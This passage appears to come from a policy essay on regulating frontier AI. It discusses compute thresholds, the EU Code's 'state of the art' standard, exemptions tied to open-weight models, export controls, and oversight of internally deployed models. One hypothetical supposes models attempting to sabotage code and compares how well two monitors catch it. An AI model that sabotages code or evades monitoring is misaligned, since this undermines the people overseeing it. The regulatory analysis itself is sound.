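Developers can also improve a system without a large training run. The law firm Fenwick & West gives the example of researchers who combined six open-weight models, giving some models' answers to others as extra input, and outperformed GPT-4o on a chat benchmark. A regulator could add up the compute behind all six models, count only the largest, or decide that nobody had trained a new model. The firm thinks it is unclear how existing thresholds would apply. The elicitation software that helped Gemini 3.1 Pro rediscover OpenAI's unit distance proof raises the same difficulty, because it changed what the model could do without changing its training compute.

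A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will become a less accurate marker of the frontier as methods improve. The EU's threshold is lower than California's, so it will cover models of a given capability for longer, but it will also cover many weaker models. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would account for better methods, because a more efficient method lowers the loss.

### The state of the art in safety methods

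The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them and reduce the dangers they pose. Under Article 55, the evaluations must reflect "the state of the art", and the Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply. Signatories promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models, modelling and estimating risk, and elicitation. They may use less advanced methods only if those methods can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

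The Code defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology" and places it beyond best practice, which depends on what providers accept. This standard is much higher than the Act's standard for high-risk systems. But the Code does not explain how to identify the forefront or who decides when experts disagree.

The April 2026 memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues) argues that a method becomes state of the art when the wider community of experts validates it, whether or not the companies that train the models have accepted it. Anyone may propose such a method, including universities, campaign groups and providers. According to The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026), validation could come from peer review, independent reproduction of the results or a structured survey of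 expert opinion.

A method would have to pass three tests, which the memo bases on precedents in EU law:

- **Availability.** Providers must be able to use the method now. An aspiration does not count. The inventor need not publish every detail if doing so would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality.** No other method should offer clearly more protection for the same burden. If a risk is high or poorly understood, the precautionary principle can justify a more expensive method.
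- **Verifiability.** Independent experts must be able to examine the claim, with documented methods and, for experiments, reproducible results.

A method can be "available" here without being sold, unlike under the market test that European data protection authorities use. A technique described in a paper could qualify as soon as providers were able to apply it. That makes sense because AI companies build most of their own safety tools and few vendors sell any.

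Eder and colleagues also propose a three-step process. Officials and experts first look for gaps, such as a new risk that no current test detects. Anyone can then develop a method that fills the gap and send the evidence to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Finally, the AI Office decides whether the method meets the three tests, with help from the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts if necessary, and announces the result. A register would list the current methods and restrict access to sensitive details. The register resembles the reference documents for industrial emissions, except that the AI Office would probably have to update it far more often.

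#### A method that only one company knows

Suppose a developer invents a monitor that detects 95% of its models' attempts to sabotage code, while the best published monitor detects 60%. The developer uses the new monitor internally and tells nobody outside the company. Under the memo's tests, the new monitor would not be state of the art, because other providers could not adopt it and independent experts could not check the 95% figure. Competitors could keep using the published monitor and still meet this standard. Even the inventor could probably do the same, although it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

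The AI Office might find out about the monitor anyway. Signatories must send it a report on each model they put on the market, describing all their safety measures and the limits of those measures. But officials have to keep trade secrets confidential, so they could know that a much better method existed and be unable to tell the companies that needed it.

One solution is partial disclosure. The company could let outside testers run the monitor under a confidentiality agreement, and the AI Office could enter the result in the register without explaining how the monitor works. Competitors would learn that 95% was achievable, much as they learned from the launch of o1 that a better way to train reasoning existed. Requiring them to reach 95% immediately would be harsh, since they might not know how. The AI Office could reasonably ask them to work towards it, and could treat the monitor as available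 only once they had a realistic way to build something similar.

The company might not want to come forward, though. A new entry in the register could require the company to do something it now does voluntarily, and would reduce whatever advantage it has over its competitors. But a company that already uses the monitor may be happy to see its competitors pay for one. The memo's secure channels for submitting evidence would make it easier to come forward, but would not give a company much reason to do so.

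#### The case for industry practice

There are reasonable arguments for asking what providers do. Providers are usually the only ones who can test a method on the largest models, and a technique that works on a small model in a university may fail on a large one. Adoption by several companies also shows that a practice is workable within a schedule and a budget. And officials can find out what companies do more easily than they can settle a scientific dispute.

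The AI Office may also lack the staff for anything more ambitious. The Code's chairs warned in 2025 that the office's employees were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow the frontier. They wanted a foresight unit and supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. A register that officials couldn't keep up to date might be worse than none, because companies would cite old entries as proof they were doing enough.

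Relying on industry practice is a problem because the industry is so small. If only five to 15 providers have these duties, a few of them could keep a good method out of the standard by not using it. They also share an interest in keeping the standard cheap to meet. Judge Hand's warning that a whole trade may lag behind seems especially apt for a trade of this size. The memo's approach is therefore the better reading of a standard that is supposed to go beyond best practice. Industry practice is still a sensible default for methods on which nobody has submitted good evidence.

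### What anyone can download or read

Some rules relax when a technology becomes public, on the reasonable view that there is little point in guarding something anyone can download. The Code, for example, requires signatories to protect their models against theft, but exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with downloadable parameters.

The US government used the same idea in an export rule of January 2025. The rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the controls would have loosened automatically as better open-weight models came out. The exemption for weaker closed models would have made no difference at first, because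 Llama 3.1-405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, had been trained with only about 4 × 10^25 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. If the rule had survived and officials had judged power by general benchmarks, the exemption would have limited the controls to little more than the closed models released in the previous three months and those not yet released. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, a company in Beijing could have loosened American export controls by publishing a better open-weight model.

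Rules of this kind also need to define when one model is inferior to another. Open-weight models have trailed closed models further in cybersecurity than on general benchmarks, so a closed model could be weaker overall than the best open-weight model and still be much better at breaking into computers. An exemption based on an average score would remove protection from a model that criminals had good reason to steal. The Code's wording does not settle whether a model must be inferior in every respect, but its purpose suggests that the model should at least be inferior in dangerous capabilities.

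China's draft of 16 October 2026 applies to techniques as well as models. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft would control 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad.

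Under this draft, selling access to a model would not make the technique behind it public. A Chinese company in OpenAI's position in the autumn of 2024, selling a reasoning model but keeping its training method secret, could have served foreign customers. It would have needed a licence to export the method, if the method was on the list. Publishing a paper like DeepSeek's would have ended the restriction. The distinction makes sense because customers can learn little about how a hosted model was trained, but the exemption also lets a company avoid the controls by publishing its method, unless other rules stop it.

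### Company policies that follow competitors

Several leading AI companies have safety policies that also depend on what other developers release. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar clause, which would also have applied if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability. In its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which depends on what other models can do.

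The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, and may annoy legitimate customers, who then switch to the less careful company. The argument against them is that every company can reason this way. One careless release lowers the standard for a second company, whose release makes it easier for a third to conclude that its own model adds little risk. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor limits how far its own standard can fall, but that limit still depends on the competitor's safeguards.

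A company that relies on such a clause has to judge its competitor's model correctly, and it cannot do so from advertised scores alone, such as Meta's for Llama 4 Maverick. It can run its own tests on a released model, but not on an internal one.

The Code of Practice is stricter about comparisons. A signatory may do less testing if its new model is no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model" that has already passed an assessment or was on the market before the Code. The signatory must also know the reference model's architecture, safeguards and other relevant details, which it normally will for its own models but not for a competitor's closed model.

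Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires an even harder comparison. According to *Time*, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and promised instead to delay development if it both considered itself the leader in AI and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. To know whether it leads, Anthropic would have to compare its best internal model with its competitors' best internal models, which it usually cannot test. Looking only at their products would make Anthropic seem further ahead than it is, and so make a delay more likely. Assuming that competitors have much better unreleased models would have the opposite effect, and few outsiders could prove that assumption wrong.

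### Duties that reach internal models

Most product laws start to apply when a product reaches the market, so they may not apply to a model that stays inside a company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers such models. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service", which can include using it themselves. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI, and to some foreign systems whose output people use there. But it exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service.

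A model that screens a company's job applicants is clearly used for more than scientific research. It is harder to classify a model that only helps design its successor. Many researchers worry most about this use because it could speed up progress without anyone outside the company seeing it. Location also matters, because a company that uses a model only in San Francisco has a good argument that it has not put the model into service in the EU.

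For general-purpose models, one of the Act's recitals suggests that a company need not comply if it uses its own model only for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. AI companies may find it hard to rely on this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If an internal model writes the software that customers use, the model is arguably essential to the service.

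SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this debate by explicitly mentioning internal use. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for the companies the act covers.

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
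|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use | disputed | yes | yes |
| Regular information for officials | safety framework; a detailed report when a model goes on the market | confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | confidential risk summaries every three months |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| How officials learn whom the law covers | providers notify the Commission of models | no register | developers register |

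#### What officials receive

The European reports contain the most technical detail. Under the Code, a company must describe how the model was trained, how it performed in tests and how it differs from the company's other products. The company must also describe the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ. The report should include any architecture or training method the company has discovered that materially advances the state of the art. The company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models on the market. The AI Office may therefore learn about parts of the research frontier long before they appear in any product.

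However, this schedule depends on product releases. The company must submit its first full report on a model when it puts that model on the market, though it may sometimes take another 15 working days if it sends an interim version. Before release, officials mainly have the company's general safety framework, which includes its estimates of when it will reach the next level of risk. A model that never goes on sale might appear only as a forecast in the report on an older model.

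The American summaries do not depend on a release, but they contain less. Kwon and Casper point out that officials get a summary of the company's risk assessment, not the test data behind it. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a fuller report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A company would write one whenever it began to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would explain why this was safe. It could usually focus on its most capable or most dangerous internal model, and would send sensitive details, such as how well it guards against misuse by its own employees, only to regulators. If companies did this, officials would have a record of when each company started using its best model, which is the information outside researchers most lack.

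#### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in these rules, one of which is unclear scope. Under both American laws, some duties begin when a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. Ten engineers who run a model all day may matter more than 1,000 employees who occasionally ask it to summarise a document.

Another weakness is that the rules assume a model stays much the same between reports. Companies can change an internal model at any time because no customers depend on a stable version. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, in which staff used several versions during the later stages of training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Neither American law specifies which changes would require a new disclosure before the next summary. Under the Code, a material change in capabilities can require a new assessment,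 but the company decides what is material.

A three-month schedule is also slow compared with the release lag. If Anthropic had sent California a summary on 20 February 2026, four days before its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, and the next on 20 May, officials would have read about the model in the newspapers before the second summary arrived. The schedule works better for models that stay internal for longer, which outsiders are also least likely to hear about.

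The third weakness is that officials depend on the companies for nearly everything they know. Officials can compare a company's account of a released model with complaints, independent tests and news reports, but an internal model produces none of these. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing a drug on people. SB 53 gives officials at least one other source by protecting some employees who report dangers, but the RAISE Act, as Kwon and Casper describe it, has no such protection.

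The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill proposed in September 2025, would let officials demand a company's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and Kwon and Casper found that the bill's penalties would apply only once a company released a system to others. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model to itself without penalty.
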